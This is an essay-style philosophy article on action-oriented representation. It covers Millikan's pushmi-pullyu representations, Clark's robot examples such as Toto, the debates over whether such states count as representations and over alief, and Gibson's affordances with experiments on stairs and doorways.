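# Action-oriented representation: states that describe and direct at once, in minds and in AI systems

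## What it means for a state to describe, to direct, or to do both

An action-oriented representation is an inner state that represents the surroundings in terms of how to act in them. The term comes from the philosopher Andy Clark and belongs to a view on which much behaviour is produced by a single state that both registers the situation and starts the response. This view rivals a familiar picture of the mind in which beliefs record how things are, desires set what to bring about, and reasoning combines the two into a decision. On that picture, a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a drink and believes that the tap is there. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree over how much of animal and human life fits the rival view. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of the question when they ask whether a trained system keeps its goals separate from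 its model of the world.

The disagreement needs some way of telling describing from directing, and many writers take theirs from a passage in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957).

### Anscombe's list

A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If both do their work well, the two lists end up with the same items, and nobody could tell from the items which list was which. The difference shows only when a list doesn't match the basket. *Against representations with two directions of fit* uses bananas as an example. If the shopping list includes bananas and the basket has none, the shopper should put bananas in the basket. Crossing them off the list would also remove the mismatch, but it would be the wrong correction. If the detective has written "bananas" and the basket has none, he should correct his record rather than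 add bananas to the basket.

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan makes the same point with a grocery list, which can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has already bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the shopper should change the contents of the bag in the first case and correct the list in the second. Philosophers now use the term "direction of fit" for whether a state should change to fit the world or the world should change to fit the state. The function of a descriptive state, such as a belief or assertion, is to match how things are, so a mismatch is an error in the state. The function of a directive state, such as a desire, intention or order, is to bring something about, so a mismatch calls for changing the world.

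Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit", and Moran and Stone deny that she had the idea either, though *Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that the shopping example fits it well enough. A more serious problem is that "fault" is a metaphor. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, asks how an unsatisfied desire differs from a prediction that turns out wrong. Suppose one person wants it to rain tomorrow, another believes that it will, and the day stays dry. Neither state matches the world. The believer ought to change her mind and the other person may go on wishing, but that only describes how sensible people respond to the mismatch. It doesn't explain what about the two states makes those responses sensible. Kissine looks for the explanation in causes (an intention, for instance, has to cause the very thing that satisfies it), while Millikan looks for it in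 biology.

### Proper function

Millikan proposes, roughly, that the list is "supposed to" match the bag in the same sense that a heart is supposed to pump blood. Nobody designed hearts, so she explains this sense historically. The proper function of a type of thing is what past things of that type did that explains why the type kept being reproduced. Pumping blood is the proper function of hearts because it helped animals survive and breed, and their offspring had hearts too.

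A proper function need not be what a thing usually does. The eyeblink reflex is for keeping things out of the eye, even though it may go off needlessly many times for each time it does so. This matters because a theory of representation has to allow for error. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, contrast Millikan's account with that of the philosopher Robert Cummins, for whom a biological function is anything a part does that contributes to the capacities of the larger system. A part has a function in Cummins's sense only if it performs that function, so it cannot malfunction. Millikan's account allows for malfunction, which gives her a way to explain how a representation can be wrong.

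A historical account can cover new states as well as inherited, fixed signals, because functions can pass from a mechanism to its products. A chameleon's skin has a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something no chameleon has ever sat on, the resulting pattern is new, but it still has the function of hiding the animal because the mechanism that made it has that function. Millikan argues that a novel belief, such as the belief that persimmons cure mumps, can likewise get a proper function from the mechanisms that form beliefs.

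She then defines the two kinds of state in different terms. A representation is directive when it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. Most desires may come to nothing, and some, like the desire to square the circle, can't be fulfilled, but they are still directive because of what the system that makes and uses desires is for. A representation is descriptive when its users can succeed, other than by luck, only if what it represents is so. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can be used for many purposes, from keeping dry to working out whether Susan returned the umbrella, but it can serve any of them properly, and not by luck, only if the umbrella is there.

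This gives an answer to Kissine's puzzle about rain. The belief that it will rain guides other decisions, and that guidance is sound only if it rains. The desire for rain belongs to a system whose function is to fulfil desires when circumstances allow. Millikan uses the same example and grants that this system may have no way to fulfil the desire for rain.

Without a further restriction, the definition of a descriptive state could count too many conditions as content. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger is near, and other beavers take cover. The slap is useful only if there is danger, but it also depends on oxygen, without which no beaver could flee. Ryder and colleagues explain that the slap does not represent oxygen because when and where beavers slap varies with when and where there is danger, not with anything about oxygen. They call such a systematic correspondence a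 mapping rule, and only conditions that appear in the rule count as content.

Because success on the receiving side fixes the content, Millikan's theory has the odd result that a state can represent something its producer cannot detect. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a creature that responds to dawn light with an inner state; on Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no predators this way". She replies that a sign and what it is about often share a common cause, as beliefs about the future do, and that the example seems odd partly because it credits the whole creature with a content that belongs only to some part of it. Her reply seems fair, though limited, and the example still suggests that people can dispute what a simple animal's state describes even when its effect on behaviour is plain.

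### The hen's food call

Some representations meet both definitions. Millikan calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. Her first worked example is the call a hen makes to her brood when she finds food.

A hen's food call has survived because chicks that came to it found food. Its proper function is therefore to bring chicks to the food, which makes it directive, with a content like "come here now and eat!". But running to the hen feeds a chick only if there is food where she is calling. Because the call needs this condition to work as it always has, it is also descriptive, with a content like "here's food now". Artiga points out in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the two contents have separate origins, since the descriptive one comes from a condition that has to hold and the directive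 one from an effect the call is supposed to have.

Millikan supposes that the hen's food call connects directly with the chick's movement, so the chick runs to wherever the hen has found food. It does so without forming a belief that there is food over there, retrieving its desire to eat, or inferring that it should go there. On this account, whatever the call produces in the chick can't be used for other purposes, as a belief could, or draw on other beliefs, as a desire could. Millikan assumes that selection has kept the call only for this effect, and that no all-purpose reasoning comes between hearing and running. She calls these assumptions reasonable but cites no experiment on chicks.

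Millikan argues that the hen's call is simpler than a report joined to an order. An animal can use a pure report only by combining it with a goal, and a pure order only by combining it with facts, so an animal that uses either must already be able to make practical inferences. Storing information with no immediate use, or holding a goal without yet knowing how to reach it, is more advanced than anything the chick needs to do. Someone who accepts the conjunction "there is food here, and you should come" can also keep the first half and reason from it, perhaps concluding that the hen has been scratching under the hedge. The chick can't do this because the call doesn't give it a separate fact to reason from. In this sense, fused states (single states that both describe and direct, with no inference joining a fact to a goal) are more primitive than a belief plus a desire. The argument ranks kinds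 of state by the abilities they require, but finding out which kind a given animal has still takes experiments.

*Against representations with two directions of fit* argues that nothing can have both directions of fit. Its main target is the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a declaration such as "I pronounce you husband and wife" has both. Suppose a shopping list with both directions includes bananas, and the basket has none. Then the list and the basket should both change. If someone crosses bananas off the list while someone else puts bananas in the basket, the two still don't match, so both should change again, and so on for ever.

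The problem arises only for a state that has both directions towards the same content. The hen's call describes food as present and directs the chicks to come, so its two contents differ. If she calls over bare ground, the call is false, even though the chicks that come have done as directed. If there is food and a chick stays put, the call is still true, and only the chick's behaviour falls short. No mismatch requires two corrections that undo each other. Human intentions, which Millikan also counts as both describing and directing, are more vulnerable to this problem because she says their two contents coincide.

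### Three things "fused" can mean

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a figure-of-eight dance, which varies with the nectar's distance and its direction relative to the sun. Other bees then fly to the nectar. Like the hen's call, the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. But Millikan cites evidence from C. R. Gallistel's book *The Organization of Learning* (1990) that bees have a mental map of their surroundings, and that the dance first makes them mark the nectar on it. This makes the dance a harder case than the hen's call, because a map seems purely descriptive. Millikan answers that the mark itself both describes and directs, assuming that the bee only ever uses it to fly to the nectar and collect it.

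Calling a state "fused" can mean three different things. A state is fused in content if it has both descriptive and directive content. It is fused in vehicle if one physical or computational item, such as a single pattern of neural activity, carries both. It is fused in use if the description's only role is to drive one response.

The grocery list shows that a description and a directive can share a vehicle without being fused in use. A household might use one sheet of paper as a shopping list and, after the trip, as an inventory. The same ink then serves as an order and a record, but anyone can also read it to guess what is for dinner. The opposite combination is possible too. Imagine an animal in which one group of cells registers where food is, another sets the heading, and the first connects only to the second. The description and the directive then have separate vehicles but are fused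 in use, because the description can only affect the heading.

Different evidence bears on each claim. On Millikan's theory, content depends on the history of the signal. A neuroscientist can look for a shared vehicle by recording from cells. Use shows up in behaviour, when circumstances call for the description to serve a second purpose. The claim about content is the easiest to satisfy, and Artiga argues that on Millikan's definitions every representation would have both kinds. Millikan's verdict on the bee's map, though, rests on use, and one of her own footnotes counts against it. If the dance points to a spot where the bee's experience has shown a large body of water, the bee does not go. The bee seems to have compared the indicated place with something else it knows about that place. Even a very simple comparison of this kind would be a second use of the location.

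### Two tests

Behavioural experiments can test fusion in use more directly than they can test the other claims. In a system that keeps facts and goals separate, either can change without the other, which suggests two tests. In the goal test, experimenters change the system's goal but not its surroundings, and see whether it has to relearn the facts. In the fact test, they change something about the surroundings and see whether the system pursues the same goal in a new way.

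A hypothetical desert animal leaves its burrow every evening, turns left at a rock and drinks at a pool. On the way it passes a patch of salt that it has never needed. In a fused version of the animal, seeing the rock when thirsty produces a left turn, and nothing else in its head concerns the route. A separated version has a map that includes the rock, the pool and the salt. Its needs change, and it can use the map to meet whichever need it has at the time.

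In the goal test, the animal has plenty of water but is deprived of salt. The separated animal walks to the salt on the first evening. The fused animal has passed the salt a hundred times, but it learned only to turn left when thirsty, so it has to find the salt by trial and error, as a newcomer would.

In the fact test, the pool dries up and a new one forms to the right of the rock. Each animal sees the new pool once, from a ridge, when it is not thirsty. The next evening, the separated animal turns right because it has revised one entry on its map and still wants water. The fused animal keeps turning left, where there is no longer any water, until the habit fades. It then loses its only way of aiming at water. Thirst may still make it restless, but won't direct it anywhere until a new habit forms.

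An animal can pass either test without having the ability the test is meant to detect. Suppose the fused animal steers by damp air instead of by the rock. If the pool is moved, the animal will follow the damp air to the new place and appear to have updated a fact, when its response has only varied with its surroundings as it always did, just as the chicks run to a new spot when the hen calls from there. The fact test therefore has to change something that the animal cannot simply sense and follow at the moment of acting. In the goal test, an animal that had learned one habit for water and another for salt would switch between them as its needs changed, without any map. The new goal must therefore be one that the animal has never pursued in that place.

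The results also come in degrees. Suppose a newcomer takes forty evenings to find the salt. If the experienced animal takes just as long, it carried nothing over from its trips to the pool, whereas finding the salt in one evening would mean it carried over nearly everything. If it takes fifteen, it has learned something about the place that was not tied to water, but less than a full map. Even when an animal passes both tests outright, description and direction may still be fused in vehicle, since the same cells could carry both the position of the pool and the pull towards it, provided that other parts of the brain can read off one without the other.

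Millikan's bee example is only partly conclusive. A fact the bee learned on earlier flights changes its response to the dance, which could not happen if the dance were rigidly linked to flight. Whether the goal survives depends on whether the bee then flies to another source of nectar or stays in the hive, but the footnote records only that the bee does not act on the dance.

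## The case from economy: Clark's robots and Millikan's human thinkers

Fused states may have come before beliefs and desires, and may also survive in animals that have both. The case for their survival rests on economy. A state with the response built in saves the time and machinery needed to work one out, and if it does the job as well, natural selection won't favour anything more elaborate. Andy Clark argues this from robots and Ruth Millikan from people. Their examples are good evidence that one vehicle can both describe and direct, but weaker evidence for fusion in use.

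### Doing without a planner

Clark set out his idea of action-oriented representation in the book *Being There* (1997). In *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind* (1998), he opposes a view he calls isolationism, according to which the brain turns sensory input into a detailed model of the surroundings, then does most of the problem-solving inside that model. The body only carries out the result. Clark's example is the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, in which the task of seeing is to construct a rich three-dimensional model from two-dimensional input.

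Such a model takes a lot of computation to build, and many tasks don't need one. Clark's coffee cup is canary yellow, so he can find it by looking for a patch of bright yellow and ignoring everything else about the room. If his brain sends his hand to wherever he is looking, it doesn't have to work out the cup's coordinates. If he needs another detail of the scene, he can look again instead of remembering it.

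The roboticist Rodney Brooks built machines along these lines. Drayson, in *What is action-oriented perception?*, explains that central reasoning had made robots slow to react, because they had to update their plans before they moved. Brooks removed the central reasoner and connected particular sensors to particular movements, in layers that do little more than switch one another on and off. One layer might move the robot about at random until it hits something, a second might then turn it until the way is clear, and a third might override the random movement to steer it towards a red light.

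A robot like this can look purposeful, but it doesn't record where anything is. Clark needed an example of a robot that stores knowledge, so he used Toto, which Maja Matarić built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Toto had a map but no separate planner to read it.

### How Toto found its way

Toto had a compass and a ring of twelve sonar sensors for measuring distances. Stein (1991), in *Imagination and Situated Cognition*, describes its software as three levels. The lowest contained simple routines for avoiding obstacles and wandering about, which together made the robot follow walls. The second level picked out landmarks. Each landmark was a broad pattern in the sonar readings, such as a wall on the left, together with a compass reading, rather than an object like a door or a desk. The third level built a map, adding a node for each new landmark and linking it to the appropriate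 neighbours. A rough measure of distance travelled helped the robot to recognise places it had visited before.

Each of these nodes was a collection of small programs, rather than an entry in a table for some other program to look up, and they all ran in parallel (Matarić, 1990, *Environment learning using a distributed representation*). Toto could therefore quickly recognise where it was. According to Matarić's technical report, *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (1990), the time needed did not grow with the number of landmarks.

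The third level dealt with destinations. A person could use three buttons to send Toto back to a landmark it had already recognised. The node for that landmark then became active, and activation spread through the map from neighbour to neighbour. Toto used this activation, which lasted until it arrived, to determine which way to head. Meanwhile, the lowest level kept it from bumping into things.

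Suppose Toto is at landmark A and someone selects landmark D. One route runs from A through B and C to D, and a shorter one runs through E. Activation spreads from D to C and E, then from C to B and from E to A. It reaches A through E first, so Toto sets off that way. No part of the system has written out a list of turns. The method could also take account of physical distance, so that Toto wouldn't choose a route with fewer landmarks if it was longer on the ground.

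It worked on a physical robot. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots*, a later chapter on the robot, Toto, reports more than 40 trials over two months in a cluttered office, where a marker on its base traced its path across the floor tiles.

Clark stresses that the map is itself the controller. No further system has to consult it and then plan a route, so the robot's knowledge is "both descriptive and prescriptive", which saves time and computation. Action-neutral representation, by contrast, may be more flexible, he says, but needs extra work before it yields a response. Clark suspects that truly action-neutral representations are rare in biology, and that only creatures with a rich public language use them.

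### Toto and the two tests

Toto does surprisingly well on the two tests for a separated system. Its destination is set separately, and in Matarić's account any landmark it knows can be the goal. Someone can therefore send Toto to a landmark it passed while exploring, even if nobody has sent it there before. The fused desert animal could not do the same with the salt.

The fact test also supports it. If Toto can't reach the goal, it detects the failure, updates the map to fit the changed facts and finds another route to the same goal. It can sense that the way ahead is blocked, but it can't sense the way round, which has to come from links it stored earlier.

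So Clark's main example of a state that both describes and directs belongs to a system that keeps its goals separate from its facts, at least on a small scale. Toto's map is fused in vehicle, because the same nodes store the layout and produce the heading, but it isn't fused in use. No place on the map has priority until someone selects a destination, and afterwards the same links can serve a trip to any landmark. The savings Clark points to come from doing without a second system to read the map, which doesn't require the robot to give up separate goals. Brooks's simpler arrangement comes much closer to fusion in use, and a robot built that way can't return to a place on request.

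Toto's separation was narrow, though. Its only goals could be visits to landmarks, and Stein notes that it could use its map only by interacting with the world. Nobody could ask it to visit an unexplored place, because its map had no node for one.

Stein extended the robot to overcome this limit. Her version, MetaToto, took in a photographed floor plan and simulated the sonar and compass readings it would get at a given point on the plan. The robot's usual exploring routines then ran on these simulated readings and built the usual kind of map. Afterwards, MetaToto could travel through the actual building to places it had never been, and its map did not distinguish these from places it had visited. Stein thought verbal directions could work the same way, with "the second left" becoming a series of short and long readings on the left.

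This result helps Clark more. MetaToto could learn from a drawing without storing the building in a neutral format, because it converted the drawing into the terms it already used to sense and move. But the conversion also separated the map further from action, since the robot no longer had to go anywhere to learn where things were.

Other philosophers define Clark's term differently. In *Reconstructing the Cognitive World* (2005), which Drayson quotes, Michael Wheeler applies it to states that are "tailored to a particular behavior" and that represent the world as specifications for possible actions. Toto's map fits this definition only if getting about counts as one behaviour. Mandik's definition in *Action-Oriented Representation* (2005) is broader and includes any representation whose content is at least partly a command, so a motor command qualifies even if it describes nothing. Mandik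 points out that Clark always requires both descriptive and directive content, which makes Clark's action-oriented representations the same as Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

Mandik's own robot, Tanky Jr., shows another way to economise. He built it from a LEGO kit with a single light sensor, which can measure brightness but not direction. To find a lamp, the robot swings the sensor to each side, compares the two readings and turns towards the brighter side. This works only if the robot has a record of where the sensor was at each reading. In one version, touch sensors on either side provided this record. In the other, Mandik removed them and the robot used the commands it had just sent to the motor. Both versions reached the light. The motor commands, which the robot needed anyway, also served as information about where its sensor was pointing, with no extra hardware.

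This saving doesn't always occur. Mandik also evolved virtual creatures that searched for food with a single moving sensor. Those that also received copies of their own motor commands did not consistently outperform those with only the sensor. He attributes this to their lack of memory, which left them unable to compare one reading with the next.

### Whether these states represent anything

Someone could extend the argument from economy and drop representation altogether. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, does not go that far, but he argues that guiding action isn't enough to make a state a representation. He imagines three people crossing an unfamiliar city. One follows a local who knows the way, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but Gładziejewski thinks only the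 third is plainly using a representation, because her success depends on a similarity between the layout of the map and that of the streets.

Gładziejewski applies the same standard to frogs. When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, cells in the retina excite cells in the optic tectum, a part of the brain, and the frog turns and snaps. The philosophers Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg call the activity in the tectum a representation. They stress that it can occur without its usual cause or its usual effect. Scraps of paper will set it off. If surgeons remove the tectum on one side, the nerve from the eye eventually grows into the other side, and the frog snaps at the mirror image of the fly's position. Gładziejewski replies that someone could rewire a light switch to produce the wrong effect, and nobody would conclude that the switch represents anything. He thinks the frog has a reflex,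 and that we can explain its successes and failures without mentioning content.

Gładziejewski criticizes theories on which guidance alone makes something a representation. Millikan's theory is not one of them, since she also requires a mapping rule between signals and conditions. But Gładziejewski requires more than a reliable correlation between a representation and what it is about. The two must be similar in structure. Toto's map meets this requirement, because the links between its nodes match the way landmarks adjoin one another, and routes succeed because of the match. The honeybee's dance meets it too, since different dances correspond to different directions and distances. The hen's food call has very little structural similarity, since it shows where the food is only by coming from the same place. If Gładziejewski is right, the hen's call, which is Millikan's simplest example, may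 be a trigger rather than a representation.

Shaun Gallagher goes further in *Are Minimal Representations Still Representations?* (2008) and denies that action-oriented representations are representations at all. On the usual understanding, a representation stands in for something and can be decoupled from the present situation, so that its owner can use it when the thing is absent. Gallagher argues that the states that guide an action as it unfolds are parts of the action and don't stand in for anything. If someone detaches them to imagine or rehearse the movement, they no longer guide an unfolding action, which was the reason for calling them action-oriented representations.

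Clark discusses a related argument about ballroom dancing. Each partner's movements continuously shape the other's, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder argues that it is too crude to say that a state inside one dancer represents the other. Clark agrees that inner representation is a hypothesis that could turn out false. People obviously think about absent friends, but it doesn't follow that inner items with identifiable contents explain how they do it.

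The best reply to Gallagher is to look at what a particular system does when it can't sense the relevant thing. While Toto is at A, it can't sense the link between E and D, but its stored version of that link still affects which way it turns. The map is decoupled from the present stimulus and stands in for part of the building. This reply works because the map isn't tied to a single response, but it wouldn't work for Toto's wall-following, which depends on what the sonar is picking up at that moment. The more thoroughly a state is fused in use, the harder it is to show that it is a representation and not just a step in a causal chain.

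Drayson distinguishes five things people may mean when they call perception action-oriented: that it evolved to guide action, that its mechanisms overlap with those of movement, that it presents things in terms of possible actions, that it feels like an invitation to act, or that nothing could perceive without being able to act. None of these claims entails another without further premises. She objects that Clark and Wheeler start from states that have close causal connections with movement and then assume that the contents of those states concern action too. A close causal connection between a state and the muscles doesn't determine what the state is about, just as the items on a grocery list don't determine whether it is a record or an instruction.

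She adds that the two claims tend to undermine each other. Suppose someone represents a mountain as climbable on one occasion and unclimbable on another. If two inner vehicles with different connections to action explain the difference, the content can be the same neutral mountain both times. If instead the person perceives climbability directly, as the psychologist James Gibson held, the reason for positing inner vehicles is no longer clear.

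Drayson says that neither author supplies the missing argument, but Millikan's theory does. On her theory, if a state's link with movement has lasted because of the movements it produced, guiding those movements is its proper function, and that makes its content directive. Mandik relies on a similar principle when he says that a state can represent whatever it has the function of causing. Drayson is right that the mechanism alone doesn't fix the content, but the mechanism and its history together might. The mountain example doesn't refute this, because the state's directive content, like that of the hen's call, need not be a second way of presenting the same thing.

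This answer depends on Millikan's account of content, and anyone who rejects that account has no reason to accept the step from mechanism to content. Those who accept it still have to face Artiga's objection that it gives every representation both descriptive and directive content. The account also fits robots awkwardly, since Toto has no ancestors and its functions would have to come from what Matarić built it to do.

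### Why people might still have fused states

Millikan's version of the economy argument is evolutionary. Organisms often become more complex when a structure that served several purposes develops into separate structures with one purpose each. She therefore expects beliefs and desires, which have one job each, to have appeared later than fused states. But a new structure need not take over all the work of the old one. If a fused state could serve some purpose at least as well as separate states, our first hypothesis should be that it still does.

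This argument is about where to put the burden of proof, and a lot depends on the words "as well". It also leaves out that once an animal has the machinery for beliefs, desires and inference, using it for one more task may require few extra resources. The argument is strongest where our ancestors already had a fused state for the same job and nothing has since made it inadequate. Not all of Millikan's human examples meet these conditions.

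Millikan's main example is intention. A woman intends to take the train to her sister's on Thursday. The intention is directive because it is supposed to get her to the station. She also plans around it, refusing a dentist's appointment that day and asking a neighbour to feed the cat. Millikan points out that the woman's brain already contains a representation of what she is definitely going to do. Making a second copy to serve as a belief about Thursday would waste space and require additional mechanisms, so it would be better to use the first for both purposes.

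Planning around one's own future is an advanced ability, so this isn't really a case of something old surviving. Here a directive state has taken on a descriptive function. Millikan notes two other differences from the hen's call. The usual fused kind of perception turns differences in the world into differences in action, while an intention turns differences in goals into differences in the future one expects. An intention's two contents are also the same, unlike the call's. The woman is to bring it about that she takes Thursday's train, and she expects that she will take it.

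The coincidence causes trouble when something goes wrong. Suppose she hears that there may be a strike. If the state is a forecast, confidence in the trip should fall. If it is a directive, she might need to make more effort, such as checking for a bus. A single state could do both only if it had separate settings for how likely the trip is and how committed she is to making it, which would remove much of the economy of using one state. Donald Davidson's example of a man making carbon copies raises a related difficulty. The man presses hard on the page, intending to make ten legible copies, but isn't at all confident that he is succeeding. If that is possible, people can intend to do something without believing that they will, although Millikan finds it plausible that they can't.

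Even if intentions work as Millikan suggests, their descriptive and directive roles aren't inseparable in use. The woman's expectation about where she will be on Thursday affects her plans for the dentist, the cat and anything else that depends on it. Her intention would be one representational vehicle with several uses, like Toto's map.

### Peas, meetings and rudeness

Social norms fit the persistence argument better. Millikan suggests that people mostly grasp norms without distinguishing what is done from what one must do. A parent who says "we don't eat peas with our fingers" is reporting a custom and enforcing it at once. Some norms apply to everyone, such as driving on the right, and others apply to people in a particular role, such as pupils raising their hands in class. Many norms coordinate people, because each person benefits from doing their part as long as the others do theirs.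 A mental state that represents both what to do and what to expect of others would keep such arrangements stable.

Millikan's account also covers conventions that coordinate nothing, such as eating peas with a fork. A mechanism for passing on useful norms would probably pass on some pointless ones as a mostly harmless side effect, which may be why people follow so many conventions blindly. She thinks society might fall apart without this unreflective way of thinking. She also says that modern people have more sophisticated mechanisms that let them separate what a norm describes from what it directs.

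People can know a norm without feeling directed by it, or at least without obeying it, and this complicates Millikan's claim. An anthropologist can learn precisely how a community eats without feeling any pull to eat that way. A child can know that we don't eat peas with our fingers, and eat them that way for that very reason. Millikan's proposal therefore has to concern what happens when people aren't thinking about a norm. But a belief about what others do, together with a standing desire to fit in, would produce much the same behaviour in those cases. Millikan has no experiment to decide between the two explanations. A useful one would remove the desire to fit in, perhaps by giving people a reason to stand out, and test whether the habit of conforming disappeared too.

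Millikan finds the same double function in public language. English has no special grammatical form for it, which she thinks is one reason nobody noticed, so speakers use ordinary statements. An officer who says "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" gives the soldier an intention without first giving him a desire to reason from. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the statement directs people to stop and lets them expect one another to stop. Millikan uses this to explain why we hesitate to call the statement true or false if everyone carries on debating. It was true in one respect, because the chair had the authority to adjourn the meeting, but it also created a false expectation that the debate would end.

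Millikan's last example is what philosophers call a thick concept, a word such as "rude" or "graceful" that seems both to describe something and to recommend an attitude to it. She compares rudeness to colour, on the traditional view that a colour is a power to produce certain sensations. Rude conduct has the power to produce a certain attitude in members of a community. The word "rude" describes the conduct as having that power, and its function is to produce the attitude in the listener. Someone who hears that a guest was rude at dinner dislikes him before meeting him. The word stays in use because listeners who later meet such people usually agree.

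Millikan isn't sure what attitudes are, and she doubts that "directive" and "descriptive" are enough to describe the attitude involved in finding something rude. She claims only that words like "rude" are close relatives of pushmi-pullyu representations. The double function of a word also doesn't show that there is a fused state behind it, because a sentence may produce two separate states in a listener, a belief about the guest and a dislike of him. The same is true of the parent's remark about peas.

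### The experience of acting, and alief

Two other proposals concern possible fused states in experience and in gut reactions. In *Agentive Experiences as Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2010), Tim Bayne considers the experience of doing something, such as raising an arm. Some philosophers treat this experience as descriptive, because it can be mistaken about whether one is acting. Searle treats it as directive, because it is part of what makes the arm go up. Bayne suggests that it could be both. This would explain why each side found its view plausible, and the agent wouldn't need separate states to control the movement and keep track of it. But as with intentions, both contents concern the same event, so the problem about mismatches returns. The feel of acting also doesn't show whether there is one underlying state or two that normally occur together.

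In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Tamar Gendler discusses people whose reactions don't match their beliefs. Many visitors to a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon tremble even though they believe it will hold them. Gendler says that they have an "alief", a state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Here that means something like registering a long drop, feeling afraid and being ready to get away. She holds that aliefs are automatic, shared with other animals and develop before beliefs. If Millikan's argument is right, we should expect humans to have kept states of this sort.

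Eric Mandelbaum argues in *Against Alief* (2013) that the notion of alief faces a dilemma. If an alief has a content that can be true or false, such as that this place is dangerous, it is hard to distinguish from states psychologists already recognise, including belief. If it is only a set of associations, it can't explain all the behaviour Gendler wants it to. Greg Currie and Anna Ichino also reject alief as a distinct state in *Aliefs Don't Exist, Though Some of Their Relatives Do* (2012), and prefer to explain her cases with more familiar states.

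Gendler's defenders can say that trembling requires only associations, not inference. That seems right for the walkway, but less so for behaviour that takes account of several facts at once. A harder question is whether the three parts make up a single state. People who enjoy heights register the same drop and may feel the same jolt, but they lean over the rail instead of backing away. If the readiness to act can vary this much while the other two parts stay fixed, then habit or temperament connects the parts, and they aren't aspects of one state.

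Even if aliefs exist, they fit poorly with the claim that fused states last because they work as well as the alternative. The visitor on the glass walkway correctly believes it is safe, while the alief wrongly represents it as dangerous. The fear may still be useful, since needless fear on a safe platform does much less harm than calm on a crumbling ledge. But that would make it a fast precaution that works alongside belief, rather than a substitute that does the same job with fewer resources.

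## Affordances: perceiving what can be done

The visitor on the glass walkway sees both the distance to the canyon floor and somewhere she could fall. The American psychologist James Gibson thought that perception generally works like this. He made up the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on vision, for what the surroundings offer an animal, whether good or bad. A ledge affords sitting and a cliff edge affords falling. If people perceive such things whenever they look around, fused states might be part of ordinary seeing. Whether they are depends on how seeing a possibility is related to acting on it.

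### What the surroundings offer

A surface affords support, on Gibson's account, if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A supporting surface that is also knee-high affords sitting, but knee-high for an adult is too high for a small child. So nobody can measure an affordance without reference to a particular kind of animal. Affordances are still not a matter of opinion, because whether a surface will support an animal doesn't depend on what the animal expects.

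Gibson claimed that people normally notice what an object affords, and attend to its separate qualities, such as colour, size and shape, only when, say, an experimenter asks them to. Psychologists had usually assumed that people perceive an object by picking out those qualities. Gibson thought that infants, too, start with affordances. His reason was that an affordance is a fixed combination of variables, which he guessed is easier to perceive than all the variables one by one.

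Gibson also thought perception could do without inner representations. Theories that posit an inner model usually assume that the eye receives only a flat, ambiguous image, which the brain has to interpret. Gibson replied that a moving animal receives far more than one image. The structure of the light around it changes in regular ways as it moves, and some of these changes correspond to facts that matter for action. For instance, when an animal is about to hit something, the thing's visible texture expands explosively.

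The psychologist David Lee showed in 1976 that this expansion is enough to work out the time left until contact. An object S metres wide and D metres away takes up an angle of roughly S/D at the eye. If it approaches at v metres per second, the angle grows at a rate of Sv/D². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives D/v, which is the time left. Suppose a car is approaching a wall 2 metres wide and 20 metres away at 10 metres per second. The angle is 0.1 radians and is growing by 0.05 radians per second, so the car will hit the wall in two seconds. A wall twice as wide and twice as far away, approached twice as fast, produces the same angle, rate of growth and time to contact. The driver can respond to the time she has left without working out the wall's size, its distance or her own speed.

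This describes what information the light contains, but not how a nervous system uses it. Something in the driver still has to respond to the ratio, and an opponent of Gibson could call that response a representation of the time to contact, though it would be much smaller than a model of the road.

### Stairs and doorways

The psychologist William Warren tested Gibson's idea on stairs in 1984. According to *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, he asked a short group and a tall group whether they could climb steps of various heights. He then found each group's critical height, which people judged climbable half the time. The tall group's was higher, but the difference disappeared when he divided the critical heights by leg length. People judged a step climbable if it was lower than 0.88 of their leg length. Someone with legs 80 centimetres long would put the limit at about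 70 centimetres, and someone with legs of 95 centimetres at about 84.

Warren also proposed a mechanical model, in which the highest climbable step equals the length of the whole leg, plus the thigh, minus the lower leg. The hip is one leg's length above the floor. If the thigh could swing straight up, the knee would be a thigh's length above the hip, and the foot would hang a lower leg's length below the knee.

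Three years later, Warren and Suzanne Whang studied doorways. People walked through openings from 35 to 70 centimetres wide, in 5-centimetre increments, and turned their shoulders if the opening was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When asked only to judge whether they could get through, both small and large participants said they needed a gap 15 to 20 per cent wider than their shoulders.

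Warren and Whang proposed that people see whether they can pass through a gap by comparing its width with their eye height, which is roughly proportional to their shoulder width. If so, making a person's eyes seem closer to the ground than they are should make the same gap look proportionally wider and easier to pass through. When the experimenters manipulated apparent eye height, judgements shifted in the predicted direction. The participants presumably still knew how big they were, so the shift suggests that they were using what they saw rather than reasoning from what they knew about their bodies.

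The ratios vary between people. Hackney and Cinelli (2011) found that older people turned their shoulders at 1.6 times shoulder width, perhaps because they needed more room for error. The ratio seems to depend on what a body can do safely as well as on its size.

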